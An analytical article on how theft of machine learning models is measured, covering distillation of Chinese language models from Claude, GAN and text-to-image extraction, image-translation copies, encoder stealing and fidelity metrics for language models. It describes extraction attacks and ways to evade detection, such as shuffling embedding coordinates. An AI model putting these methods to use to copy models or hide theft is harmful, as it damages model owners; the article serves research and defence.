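Independent writers have tried to estimate the contribution anyway. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a newsletter article responding to Anthropic's February figures, dismisses DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges as negligible. For Moonshot and MiniMax together, it estimates 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. That much data could meaningfully improve the later stages of training, since a comparable dataset for the open model Olmo 3 had only 20 billion tokens. But the article does not consider distillation a crucial factor and warns that data from a stronger model sometimes makes the student worse.

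Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that MiniMax collected perhaps 100 billion tokens. The assumptions in Interconnects would put the figure at 130 to 325 billion. Converting exchanges into tokens therefore leaves a threefold uncertainty, and the token count doesn't measure what the model learned from them.

Epoch AI then estimates how much computing power distillation saves, using smaller models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1. Distillation cut the computing power needed by several orders of magnitude on MATH, a test of competition mathematics, but only several-fold on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Epoch AI calls the evidence patchy and weakly guesses that the saving is several-fold across a broad range of abilities. That would narrow, but not close, the roughly tenfold gap in computing power between the leading labs and their poorer rivals.

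The Zyphra researcher thinks even this kind of help is overrated. According to the post, another model's solutions mainly give a new model a start on hard problems, and most of the improvement comes from reinforcement learning on the new model's own attempts, which a lab has to run itself.

The best evidence for this view comes from an experiment that is close to a no-victim control. DeepSeek trained one version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, without first training it on worked solutions. The training was less efficient and the result somewhat odd, but the model did learn to reason. The control is imperfect because a model can learn from a victim that its developers never queried. Reasoning written by AI models is now widespread on the internet, and according to the post, Microsoft probably did not remove all of it from the training data of a more recent model.

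The Zyphra researcher also says the company trains on other models' outputs, so it has an interest in the practice, just as Anthropic has an interest in stopping it.

Jamestown's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* calls distillation essential to the rise of Chinese models, citing Chinese papers that describe how to extract reasoning from leading models and avoid detection. Those papers are good evidence of intent and method, but they can't show how much worse the finished models would have been without distillation.

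A comparison with the victim does not settle the question either. A White House memorandum of April 2026 said that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, disputes this, citing the cybersecurity skills of the Chinese model GLM 5.1. A model that beats its supposed victim at something probably has other sources of ability, as the ViT-L/16 copy did, but it may still have learned a great deal from the victim.

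Distillation is also only one of several American inputs to Chinese models. In the LessWrong forum post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) list smuggled chips, purchased training environments, espionage and returning staff, and the use of US models in research, alongside the Chinese labs' own computing power, talent and data. An estimate that credits distillation with everything these labs did not invent themselves would be too high.

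For a proper control, a lab would have to train the same model twice, once with Claude's outputs and once with substitutes from its own models or from people. Only the accused labs could do this with their own data and methods. Anthropic's new countermeasures may provide a rough alternative. If they really have cut the harvested data by 90% or more, and the labs' next models improve markedly more slowly, that would suggest the data had mattered. But the labs could switch to other companies' models, and their chips, staff and methods would be changing at the same time.

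## When is fidelity undefined?

Fidelity is undefined when the copy and the victim have no inputs in common, when the victim has no single answer to an input, or when there is no rule for deciding whether two outputs count as the same. Image generators have the first two problems, so researchers compare whole collections of generated images instead of matching outputs one by one. For models that turn one image into another, fidelity is easy to define, but there is often no correct output to use for scoring functionality.

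### What the formula takes for granted

The general definition of fidelity applies a similarity function S to copy(x) and victim(x). Jagielski and colleagues wrote it for classifiers that accept the same inputs and return probabilities over the same classes, so every term in it exists. For other kinds of model, one can read three conditions off the formula (they are an analysis of the definition, not an established list):

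- The same x goes into both models, so both have to accept it.
- The expression victim(x) has to stand for one output. A model that draws a new picture each time someone enters "a red bicycle" has only a range of possible outputs.
- S compares the two outputs, so they have to belong to a space in which sameness means something.

The last condition fails when the victim and the copy use different label sets, but this is easy to fix. Suppose the victim sorts photographs into cats and dogs, and the copy names breeds. "Poodle" never equals "dog", but a table that assigns each breed to its species makes the answers comparable. The score then depends on the table and can hide detail that the copy failed to learn. If the victim names breeds and the copy names only species, the copy could reach 100% agreement after the conversion without having learned any breeds. Embedding models, which return lists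 of numbers with arbitrary axes, need a different fix.

### Undefined or only unmeasured?

If a condition fails, fidelity is undefined, and extra queries will not produce a score. Often the conditions hold but the score is unknown, for example because the owner has withdrawn the victim, the service has blocked the attacker's account, or the victim leaves something it computed out of its answers, such as a language model's private reasoning.

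*Imitating the Functionality of Image-to-Image Models Using a Single Example* (2024) describes an attacker who takes one input image and its output from a figure in a published paper and trains a copy of the model on that pair. This can work because in many such models each output pixel depends on only a small patch of the input, so one picture supplies many small training examples. Fidelity to the victim on new images is well defined, since the victim would return a particular output for each one, but an attacker who has only the figure can't find out what those outputs are.

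Whether fidelity is defined for a refused request depends on whether the victim is the model or the whole service. A filter may block a request that the model behind it would have answered. Fidelity to the model is then unmeasured on that input, but fidelity to the service can still be measured, because the refusal is one of the service's outputs and a copy can match it.

Rerouting is harder to notice. *RAPID* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on protecting image services, mentions that when Anthropic identifies a request to Claude Fable 5 as distillation, it passes the request to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. An attacker who overlooked this would measure agreement with a mixture of the two models.

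### A perfect copy can disagree on every code

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers, called a code, into an image, and the discriminator learns to distinguish these images from real ones. After training, the owner normally keeps only the generator, which always returns the same image for the same code.

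Many services would draw the code themselves and return only the image. The user then never has an input to pass to the copy, so there is no x in the formula.

Revealing the codes would make it possible to compute a score, but the score wouldn't be useful. Let G be the victim, and let the copy be G'(z) = G(−z). If the codes are symmetric about zero, −z is as likely as z, so both generators have the same distribution of images. For example, suppose the code is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The victim draws a cat for 1 and a dog for −1, and the copy does the reverse. The two generators produce different pictures for every code, but each produces half cats and half dogs, so nobody who saw only the pictures could tell them apart.

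Besides flipping the sign, the copy could use the numbers in a code in a different order, since they are usually independent and drawn from the same distribution. It might even take codes of a different length. An attacker wants a stolen generator to produce the same kind of images in the same proportions, which a code-by-code score doesn't measure.

### Comparing collections instead of pairs

The usual substitute is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares two sets of images. Researchers pass every image through Inception, a network trained to classify ImageNet pictures, and record 2,048 numbers that describe its visual features. They then compute the mean μ of these features for each set, along with the covariance matrix Σ, which records how the features vary together:

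FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, the formula reduces to (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², where σ is the standard deviation. If one set has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and the other has 6 and 4, the distance is 1 + 4 = 5, where lower is better.

FID has no fixed scale, so a value of 20 can't be converted into a percentage of agreement, and what counts as low depends on the subject of the images. A value of 0 would show that the means and covariances match, but not that the two generators are the same. FID also tends to be too high when the image sets are small.

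### "Accuracy" and "fidelity" with their meanings swapped

*Model Extraction and Defenses on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Hu and Pang, 2021) uses FID to measure how well one GAN can copy another. The basic attacker doesn't know the victim's architecture and has only images the victim generated. The owner may have published these images, or the attacker may have obtained them by submitting codes. Either way, the attacker trains a new GAN on the images without using the codes that produced them. In one test, the attacker drew codes from a distribution other than the one used to train the victim, and the results barely changed.

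Hu and Pang swap the usual meanings of accuracy and fidelity. Their "accuracy" is the FID between the copy's images and the victim's, which corresponds to what other papers call fidelity. Their "fidelity" is the FID between the copy's images and the victim's training data, which is closer to functionality, since a GAN's task is to produce images like those it was trained on. Lower is better for both, so when they write that a copy's fidelity is higher than the victim's, they mean that it is worse.

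The table gives their results with 50,000 generated images. The victims and copies use two designs, PGGAN and SNGAN, and the training data are CelebA (about 200,000 faces) or LSUN-Church (about 126,000 pictures of churches).

| Victim | Training data | Copy | Victim to training data | Copy to victim (their "accuracy") | Copy to training data (their "fidelity") |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGGAN | Faces | PGGAN | 3.40 | 1.02 | 4.93 |
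| PGGAN | Faces | SNGAN | 3.40 | 4.49 | 9.29 |
| PGGAN | Churches | PGGAN | 5.88 | 1.68 | 8.28 |
| PGGAN | Churches | SNGAN | 5.88 | 6.11 | 14.05 |
| SNGAN | Faces | PGGAN | 7.60 | 1.39 | 9.57 |
| SNGAN | Faces | SNGAN | 7.60 | 5.34 | 17.32 |
| SNGAN | Churches | PGGAN | 12.72 | 2.21 | 14.56 |
| SNGAN | Churches | SNGAN | 12.72 | 8.76 | 30.04 |

A capable copy mattered more than a matching design. PGGAN copied the SNGAN victims far more closely than another SNGAN did.

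Every copy was further from the training data than its victim, because the victim only approximates its training data and the copy only approximates the victim. Hu and Pang showed this by sorting images into 30 clusters. The victim produced common kinds of image more often than they occurred in the training data and rare kinds less often, and the copies exaggerated both tendencies.

The two distances limit each other, as accuracy and fidelity do for classifiers. The square root of FID behaves like an ordinary distance, so the direct route from the copy to the data can't be longer than the route through the victim:

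√FID(copy, data) ≤ √FID(copy, victim) + √FID(victim, data)

The copy's root distance to the data also can't be smaller than the difference between the two terms on the right. For the first row of the table, the victim's quality and the copy's closeness to the victim only limit the copy's FID to the training data to between about 0.7 and 8.1. The actual value was 4.93.

More queries narrowed the gap slowly. With 90,000 generated faces instead of 50,000, the same copy's distance to the training data fell from 4.93 to 4.44. Adding 30% of the victim's real training images to the original 50,000 reduced it to 3.78, close to the victim's own 3.40. Hu and Pang conclude that real data can overcome a limit that queries can't. But the copy with real images had trained on about 110,000 images. In a fairer comparison, with about 70,000 images each, the distance was 4.54 with some real images and 4.65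 with only generated ones, a much smaller advantage.

A real attacker couldn't calculate any of these distances to the training data, because the data are secret. Hu and Pang therefore chose the version of the copy from each training run that was closest to the victim, and reported that version's distance to the data.

They also copied StyleGAN, a stronger model trained on more than three million bedroom pictures, and used the copy as the starting point for a generator of classroom pictures. The result had an FID of 16.47, compared with 20.34 for a generator trained from scratch. Starting from the stolen model helped, but this comparison doesn't show that the attacker needed the victim. The matching control would start from a model trained on 50,000 real bedroom pictures, which are publicly available.

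### Text-to-image services

Diffusion models, which power most text-to-image services, start from random noise and remove it step by step until an image that fits the user's prompt remains. Attacker and victim can share the prompt as a common input, but the service keeps the starting noise private, and the same prompt produces a different image each time. The second condition therefore fails, as it does for language models that sample their answers.

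Fidelity could still be defined by comparing the two models' output distributions for each prompt. For example, one could generate many images from both models for the prompt "a red bicycle", measure the distance between the two sets, and average this distance over all prompts. This would require many images from the victim for every prompt. Pooling the images from all prompts and computing one FID requires fewer queries, but it can hide a serious failure. If half the prompts ask for cats and half for dogs, a copy that always draws the wrong animal could still have an excellent pooled score.

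Research on stealing these models is recent. *Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a survey of their safety, found a lack of work on extracting them, although *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) mentions attacks on text-to-image models. Two papers from 2026 that propose defences use different measures of a successful copy.

In *Safeguarding Text-to-Image Generative Models Against Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) count an attack as successful if the copy matches the victim's distribution and behaviour, but they measure only style. They created the victims by adapting Stable Diffusion 1.5, a public image model, to each of 28 painters, using four to six artworks per painter. The attacker collected images the victims generated and used them to fine-tune the unadapted Stable Diffusion 1.5. The CSD score measures how similar two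 sets of images are in style, with higher values for closer matches. Copies of unprotected victims scored 0.830 with one training method and 0.792 with another.

Those figures are hard to interpret without knowing how two batches of the victim's own images would score, since that is the highest score a copy could reasonably reach. The attacker also started from the same public model as the victim, so the styles might already have been more alike. The shared starting model probably made little difference, because a copy based on a later version, Stable Diffusion 2.1, reached 0.845.

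Wang and colleagues describe the attacker's aim more broadly, as transferring the victim's prompt alignment, visual style, output distribution and specialised behaviour. But none of their four scores compares the copy's image with the victim's for the same prompt. Three rate the copy's images for quality, appeal or likely human preference. The fourth is FID to a "target reference", which would measure imitation if the reference images came from the victim, and something closer to functionality if they were real pictures.

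The attacker fine-tuned SSD, another public image model, on 500 images from each victim. SSD scored 4.63 for the quality of its animal faces before this training and between 3.02 and 3.61 afterwards, even with unprotected images. Across four victims and four subjects, training on the victim's images lowered quality in 15 of 16 cases.

One of the victims was SSD itself, so the attacker apparently started with a perfect copy and made it worse. The experiment therefore can't show that the unprotected attack stole anything, though it can still show whether protected images damage the copy more than unprotected ones, which is what Wang and colleagues wanted to know.

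### When there is no correct answer

An image translation model changes a picture, for example by repainting a photograph in the style of Monet. If the model returns a fixed output for each input, all three conditions for fidelity hold, because anyone can send the victim and the copy the same photograph and compare the results. Accuracy usually can't be measured, because Monet never painted most of the scenes in people's photographs, so there is no correct output to compare with.

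*Good Artists Copy, Great Artists Steal* (Szyller, Duddu and colleagues, 2021), the first paper on stealing such models, therefore treats the victim's outputs as the ground truth. Its attacker aims to match the victim rather than improve on it, and succeeds if the two models' outputs are approximately equal.

The victim's answers also make the attacker's training easier. The victim had to learn from unpaired photographs and paintings, but the attacker gets a painted version of every photograph and can train on the pairs directly.

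*Towards Model Extraction Attacks in GAN-Based Image Translation via Domain Shift Mitigation* (Mi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives separate formulas for capability and fidelity. The capability score is the distance from the copy's outputs to the target domain, such as real pictures of zebras, and the fidelity score is the distance from the copy's outputs to the victim's on the same inputs. The table shows FID values from both papers.

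| Source | Task | Victim to real examples | Copy to real examples | Copy to victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szyller and colleagues | Photograph to Monet | 49.59 | 53.99 | 15.38 |
| Szyller and colleagues | Selfie to anime | 56.06 | 69.42 | 19.67 |
| Mi and colleagues | Horse to zebra | 63.08 | 82.63 | 57.87 |
| Mi and colleagues | Photograph to Van Gogh | 109.78 | 110.00 | 59.09 |

Mi and colleagues note that capability and fidelity can vary independently. The triangle inequality applies to FID here too, so the two aren't strictly independent, but the limits are very loose. The zebra copy's distance to real zebras could have been anywhere from about 0.1 to 242. The zebra and Van Gogh copies were about equally far from their victims, yet the Van Gogh copy almost matched its victim's capability and the zebra copy fell well short.

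FID is an odd choice for the last column because it ignores which of the two models' outputs came from the same photograph, and measuring fidelity requires that pairing. Shuffling the copy's outputs among the input photographs would leave the score unchanged. FID is also sensitive to test set size. On a different test set of only 100 selfies, the anime copy's distance to the victim was 106.63, compared with 19.67 on more than 13,000. Some of that difference may come from the small sample rather than worse imitation.

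Szyller and colleagues also asked 125 people to rate the images from 1 to 5 for how closely they resembled a Monet or an anime character. For Monet, the victim's images averaged 3.20 and the copy's averaged 2.91. For anime, the averages were 3.11 and 3.08. The Monet difference was statistically significant, but it fell within the 0.3 standard deviations that the researchers treated as equivalent.

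These ratings measure functionality without a ground truth for each image, but they don't measure fidelity. Two quite different anime faces can be equally convincing, and Szyller and colleagues found such pairs among their results.

Some translation tasks do have correct answers. Super-resolution models enlarge small images, so researchers can shrink a sharp photograph and compare the model's enlargement with the original. On one test set, Szyller and colleagues' copy scored higher than the victim on structural similarity to the originals (0.80 compared with 0.74, where 1 is identical) but lower on a measure based on pixel errors (23.24 compared with 24.67, where higher is also better). So even with a ground truth, whether the copy outperformed its victim depended on the choice of S.

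Functionality can also be defined but unmeasured. Mi and colleagues attacked three commercial services from Imglarger and Baidu that turn photographs into cartoons, using 2,000 images for each attack. They couldn't calculate capability because the companies' cartoon data are secret, so they reported only the distance to the victim. It ranged from 51.67 to 64.65 and was lower on every service than for Szyller and colleagues' earlier method.

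Mi and colleagues conclude that they successfully replicated the services. Their attack scored better than the earlier one, but they used only 150 to 200 test images per service, and the scores have no natural reference point. They could have created one by running a freely available cartoon filter on the same photographs and measuring how close an unrelated model gets to the victim.

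## How is theft measured when the victim returns embeddings?

An embedding model, or encoder, returns a list of numbers (an embedding) instead of a label, so researchers can't directly measure how often a copy's labels match the victim's. They usually train a small classifier on top of each encoder and compare the classifiers. This shows how useful the copy is and, less directly, how closely it imitates the victim. Comparing the embeddings directly makes sense mainly when the copy has to work with embeddings the victim has already produced.

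### Why label agreement has nothing to compare

An encoder turns an image or text into a vector, often hundreds or thousands of numbers long, that describes its features. Developers can train image encoders without labels by contrastive learning, in which the encoder learns to give similar vectors to two altered versions of the same picture and dissimilar vectors to different pictures. Customers pay for the vectors and use them to build their own tools, such as a traffic sign classifier.

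The numbers in an embedding don't stand for classes, so the largest one doesn't indicate a predicted class. In *StolenEncoder*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2022) treated the vectors as class probabilities and trained a copy with a standard method for classifiers. A traffic-sign classifier built on that copy was 9.54% accurate, compared with 79.43% for one built on a copy trained to match the vectors.

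Vectors can be compared directly, for example by cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. But this can miss a perfect theft. Suppose the victim returns two numbers per picture, and the copy returns the same vectors rotated by 90 degrees, so that (3, 4) becomes (−4, 3). The cosine similarity is

(3 × (−4) + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0

and it is 0 for every other picture too. Now suppose a classifier scores the victim's vectors (a, b) by computing 2a + b, which gives 10 for this picture. A classifier retrained on the copy's vectors can compute −a + 2b, which also gives 10. The two scores match on every picture, so the classifiers always agree.

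A linear classifier can compensate for any reversible linear change to the vectors, including stretching some axes more than others. Rotating the vectors doesn't change the results of a search for the nearest ones, but stretching them unevenly can.

If the victim returns 3,072 numbers and the copy returns 768, the cosine similarity between them is undefined. *Giga-Embeddings* (2026), a paper on text encoders, notes that matching vectors directly requires equal dimensions or an extra learned projection. Its method instead uses each model to compute the similarities between a query and a set of candidate texts, then compares the two sets of similarities. The vectors can differ in length because each model produces one similarity per candidate.

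### Comparing accuracy on other tasks

Liu and colleagues measured success as follows:

1. They chose a task with correct labels, such as recognising traffic signs.
2. They passed the task's training pictures through the victim and trained a small classifier on the resulting vectors. Its accuracy on test pictures is the Target Accuracy.
3. They repeated this with the copy to get the Stolen Accuracy.

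The table shows some of the results. The victims are OpenAI's CLIP, a commercial service from Clarifai, and an encoder the researchers trained on CIFAR-10.

| Victim | Queries | Task | Target Accuracy | Stolen Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 encoder | 2,500 | Traffic signs | 80.67% | 79.43% |
| CIFAR-10 encoder | 2,500 | House numbers | 59.63% | 77.04% |
| CLIP | 113,000 | Traffic signs | 80.46% | 74.50% |
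| CLIP | 113,000 | House numbers | 70.87% | 71.27% |
| Clarifai | 5,000 | Traffic signs | 61.00% | 58.16% |
| Clarifai | 5,000 | House numbers | 67.21% | 68.42% |

On every task, the Stolen Accuracy was at least 98% of the Target Accuracy for victims the researchers trained themselves, and at least 93% for three encoders from Google, OpenAI and Clarifai. The queries used to steal the Clarifai encoder cost $16, while the Clarifai vectors needed to train and test the classifiers cost $931.60.

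These scores measure functionality, and a high score can indicate low fidelity. A perfect copy of the CIFAR-10 encoder would return the same vectors as the victim, so its house-number classifier should be about 60% accurate, like the victim's. The actual copy's classifier reached 77%, so the copy must have returned different vectors. Liu and colleagues suspect it scored higher because the attacker's ImageNet pictures resembled house numbers more than the victim's training pictures did.

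They also trained a control encoder by contrastive learning on the attacker's 2,500 pictures alone, without querying the victim. Its accuracy on traffic signs was 71.40%, compared with 79.17% for the stolen encoder in the same experiment. The stolen encoder kept 98% of the victim's accuracy, but the control already had 89% of it. With only 1,500 pictures, querying the victim added 11.3 points, up from 7.8 with 2,500.

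Querying the victim can also leave the attacker worse off. A copy trained to match the victim's vectors on the 2,500 original pictures, without any altered versions, reached only 51.50%. The published control covers only traffic signs, the hardest of the four tasks. On handwritten digits, every victim and copy scored above 96%, and an encoder trained without the victim might have too.

### Comparing the classifiers' answers

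*Can't Steal?* (Sha, He and colleagues, 2022) measured a form of label agreement by training one linear classifier on the victim's vectors and another on the copy's, then counting how often the two predicted the same label. The paper used this score to test whether vectors make theft easier than labels do. In one attack, the victim returned its vectors, and the copy learned to minimise the squared difference from them. In another, the victim returned only the labels predicted by a CIFAR-10 classifier built on the same encoder.

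| Attacker's queries | Agreement when stealing embeddings | Agreement when stealing labels |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 pictures | 0.785 | 0.712 |
| House numbers | 0.507 | 0.192 |

The advantage of vectors was much larger when the queries were unrelated to the task. With ten classes, random guessing would give an agreement of about 0.1, so the copy trained on labels for house numbers had learned very little.

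But the comparison may favour embeddings. The classifier on top of the embedding copy learns from CIFAR-10's correct labels, while a copy trained on the victim's labels can already classify pictures without that training. Dziedzic, Dhawan and colleagues (2022) checked this in *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction* by also giving the label copy a new final layer trained on correct labels. The table shows accuracy on three tasks. STL10 is a collection of photographs similar to CIFAR-10.

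| Model | CIFAR-10 | STL10 | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | 79.0% | 67.9% | 65.1% |
| Copy from embeddings | 75.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |
| Copy from labels, new final layer | 66.9% | 56.0% | 38.1% |
| Copy from labels, as stolen | 65.6% | 52.4% | 32.1% |

The new layer added 1.3 to 6 points, and the embedding copy was still well ahead. The attacker's 9,000 queries apparently came from CIFAR-10's test set, which has only 10,000 pictures, so the copies may have trained on some of the pictures used to test them. The embedding copy was also ahead on the other two tasks, which don't have this problem.

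Sha and colleagues found that agreement and accuracy rose together, with accuracy at about 0.94 times agreement, and concluded that agreement is also a useful measure of an attack. The same finding suggests that agreement adds little information beyond accuracy. Their attack, Cont-Steal, pulls the copy's vector for a picture towards the victim's vector for it and pushes it away from the vectors of other pictures. With CIFAR-10 queries, it reached an agreement of 0.845 and an accuracy of 0.854. Since agreement was lower than accuracy, the copy corrected more of the victim's mistakes than it repeated. Most of the agreement came from both classifiers being right.

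They also tested whether the stolen encoder helps an attacker fool the victim. Adversarial images built on the copy with projected gradient descent reduced the accuracy of the victim's classifier from about 73% to 20.3%. As a control, which studies of transferability often lack, they built images on an unrelated network trained on house numbers, and these reduced accuracy to 24.6%. The theft therefore accounted for only about 4 points of the drop.

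### What the agreement depends on

Agreement between two classifiers only indirectly measures agreement between two encoders. Dziedzic, Duan and colleagues (2022), in *Dataset Inference for Self-Supervised Models*, object that a single task reduces each vector to one label, and that the result also depends on the task data and how the classifiers are trained.

How good a copy looks can depend on the task used to test it. In the other paper by Dziedzic's group, one copy of an ImageNet encoder, made with 250,000 queries, reached 90.2% accuracy on pictures of clothing, close to the victim's 91.9%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it reached only 57.0%, compared with the victim's 71.45%. Easy tasks need only a few of the features in a vector, so a copy can lack the rest without losing accuracy on them.

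The type of classifier determines which differences between the encoders affect the result. Sha and colleagues used a linear layer, which can compensate only for linear changes. Liu and colleagues used a network with two hidden layers, which can also compensate for some nonlinear changes, so it may make a copy look better.

Agreement also depends on the classifiers' random seeds, so even a perfect copy might not reach 100%. The effect should be smaller for a linear classifier, whose training normally leads to nearly the same solution each time. Training the copy adds more variation. Sha and colleagues report agreement of 0.812 in one experiment and 0.832 in another for what appears to be the same attack on the same victim, so a lead of one or two points over a rival attack could be due to chance.

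Comparing two classifiers trained on the victim's own vectors with different seeds would give the highest realistic score, and comparing one of them with a classifier trained on an independent encoder's vectors would give the baseline.

### Scores that need no classifier

Dziedzic, Duan and colleagues proposed two scores for the quality of a copied encoder that don't depend on a downstream task. Their paper is mainly about dataset inference, a test of whether an encoder derives from a particular private training set. The test looks for a statistical difference between the encoder's vectors for that training set and its vectors for new data. They needed the scores to find out whether the test worked better on better copies.

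The cosine score is the average absolute cosine similarity between the two encoders' vectors for the same pictures. The mutual information score estimates how much one encoder's vectors reveal about the other's:

I = H(victim) + H(other) − H(victim and other together)

H is entropy, a measure of how much information the vectors contain. The researchers rescaled the result so that an encoder with random weights scores 0 and the victim scores 1. The table compares three encoders with a victim trained on house numbers.

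| Encoder | Mutual information score | Cosine score |
|---|---|---|
| Copy stolen with CIFAR-10 queries | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| The same copy with its numbers shuffled | 0.94 | 0.003 |
| Independent encoder trained on CIFAR-10 | 0.90 | 0.009 |

A thief could hide the theft by shuffling the numbers in every vector into the same new order, which leaves the copy just as useful but reduces the cosine score almost to zero. Shuffling does not change the mutual information score, but that score differs little between the stolen copy and an encoder that never queried the victim.

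Dziedzic and colleagues think the independent encoder scored so high because they could only approximate mutual information. A more basic reason may also be that mutual information counts any relationship between the vectors, however complicated, and two good encoders keep much of the same information about a picture.

The published cosine scores for unrelated encoders are also lower than expected. Unrelated vectors of 512 numbers should have an average absolute cosine of around 0.035, so the researchers may have averaged the scores before taking absolute values. Even at 0.035, unrelated encoders would still score far below the stolen copy's 0.69.

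A better score would ignore rotation and shuffling but still distinguish a copy from an unrelated encoder. One candidate is the orthogonal Procrustes distance, which finds the rotation or reflection that best aligns the two sets of vectors and measures the remaining difference. For the two-dimensional example, that difference is zero. Carlini and colleagues similarly aligned a language model's recovered last layer with the true one before measuring the error. Another candidate, centred kernel alignment, compares the two models' similarities between pairs of inputs, so it also works when their vectors have different numbers of dimensions. Dziedzic and colleagues considered both measures too general for their purpose and noted that such measures sometimes disagree.

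If researchers allow any linear map instead of only rotations, they can align almost any two encoders perfectly when the vectors have 2,048 numbers and the test has 2,048 pictures or fewer. They therefore have to fit the map on one set of pictures and measure the error on another.

Direct scores can also miss a theft if the attacker trains the copy further. Sha and colleagues measured a cosine score of 0.393 for a stolen encoder. After they fine-tuned it for a task, the score fell to 0.00, the same as for an independent encoder.

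### When the copy must use the victim's coordinates

A rotated copy would be useless for one common use of embeddings, which is searching a database of vectors that the victim has already produced. A search service encodes each document once and stores the vectors. It then encodes each user's query and returns the documents with the nearest vectors. To search an existing database without encoding every document again, a copy must produce query vectors that match the victim's coordinates. In this case, cosine similarity to the victim's vectors is a legitimate measure of fidelity.

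Developers already distil encoders for this purpose. *LEAF* (2025) trains small models in a larger model's embedding space, so that the large model can encode the documents and a small one the queries. *NanoVDR* (2026) does the same for images of documents. It trains a small text-only model to match a larger model's query vectors, so the small model can search the larger one's document vectors without having been trained on images.

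Tamber, Xian and Lin (2024) applied the idea to theft in *Can't Hide Behind the API*. They copied text-embedding services from OpenAI and Cohere for under $300 each by training BERT on up to 8.7 million texts and their vectors. They then tested each copy in place of the victim for embedding queries only, documents only, and both. The table shows results for their larger copies on BEIR, a collection of search tasks from many fields. The score, nDCG@10, runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results.

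| Queries encoded by | Documents encoded by | Cohere | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | Victim | 52.8 | 52.5 |
| Copy | Victim | 51.9 | 47.4 |
| Victim | Copy | 47.3 | 49.7 |
| Copy | Copy | 47.1 | 46.7 |

The last row measures how well the copy works on its own, and rotating its embeddings would not change the result. The middle rows measure whether the copy's embeddings fit the victim's coordinates. They overstate the copy's ability because the victim still embeds either the queries or the documents. The Cohere copy was almost a drop-in replacement for embedding queries. Tamber and colleagues suspect that Cohere's model was easier to steal because, like the copy, it is based on BERT.

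The results also depended on the test data. The attacker's training texts came from a collection of web passages. On search tasks from that collection, the copy of Cohere's model scored 71.8 when it encoded both the queries and the documents, compared with 71.1 for the victim.

In the same study, the smaller copy describes a text with 768 numbers, and a final linear layer converts these into the 3,072 that OpenAI's model returns. The copy needs this layer to search the victim's database. When the copy encodes both the queries and the documents, its coordinates don't have to match the victim's, and removing the layer made little difference. The average score on six test sets was 53.8 without the layer and 53.3 with it.

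All these search scores measure functionality, because they depend on which documents people judged relevant. A fidelity score would compare the documents that the two models retrieve. If eight of the copy's top ten results were also in the victim's top ten, the overlap would be 80%. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) mentions both ranked and unranked versions of this comparison.

Good search results alone are weak evidence of theft. Tamber and colleagues cite a BERT-based model from other researchers that scored 55.1 on a standard search benchmark, compared with 55.4 for OpenAI's model and 55.0 for Cohere's. Success at searching the victim's stored vectors is much stronger evidence, because nothing in independent training would lead an encoder to use the same coordinates.

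## How is theft measured when the victim is a language model?

A language model usually samples its answers, so the same prompt can produce different text each time. Counting identical answers would therefore give a higher score to a copy that is more predictable than its victim. Researchers can measure fidelity more accurately by comparing the probabilities the two models give to possible answers, or by comparing several sampled answers per prompt. With only one text from each model, they have to score how similar the texts are. In a benchmark from October 2026, copies with the same accuracy differed widely on such a score, and most of their accuracy probably came from training before the theft.

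### Why exact match fails

A language model generates text one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one at random according to those probabilities, and adds it to the text.

Suppose the victim answers a certain prompt with A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. A perfect copy does the same. If a researcher draws one answer from each model, the two match with probability

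0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

A copy that always answers A matches the victim 60% of the time, so exact match ranks it above the perfect copy. If p(y) and q(y) are the victim's and the copy's probabilities of giving the answer y, then

match rate = Σ p(y) × q(y)

The expected match rate is highest when the copy always gives the victim's most likely answer. So an attacker who chose between copies by match rate would pick one that lacks the variety of the victim's answers.

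The 52% is the victim's self-agreement, or how often it gives the same answer when asked twice. A perfect copy should match the victim at that rate, so a match rate of 60% shows a difference between the models, just as 45% would.

A match rate equal to the self-agreement doesn't prove that the copy is perfect. If the victim gives three answers with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, its self-agreement is 38%. A copy with probabilities 0.6, 0 and 0.4 also matches it 38% of the time, although it never gives the second answer and gives the third twice as often.

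The total variation distance avoids this problem. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities, which equals the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of answers. The distance is 0 for the perfect copy, 0.4 for the copy that always answers A, and 0.3 for the copy in the three-answer example.

Exact match is even less useful for long answers. If two runs of the victim choose the same next token nine times in ten, they produce the same 200 tokens less than once in a billion attempts. Small differences in probability also add up. A copy with a total variation distance of 0.01 from the victim at each token can have a distance of up to 0.87 over 200 tokens.

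Researchers can remove the randomness by setting the model's temperature to zero. Temperature controls how often a model picks less likely tokens, so at zero the model always picks the most likely one, and the ordinary fidelity formula works again. But in the first example, the perfect copy and the copy that always answers A would both score 100%.

### Comparing token probabilities

Some services return the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the text. A common way to compare them is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

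KL = Σ p(y) × log(p(y)/q(y))

The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical and has no upper limit. In the first example, a copy that answers A 90% of the time has a divergence of 0.31. A copy that always answers A has an infinite divergence, because it assigns zero probability to an answer the victim sometimes gives. Swapping the two models in the calculation changes the result, and the copy that always answers A then has a divergence of only 0.51.

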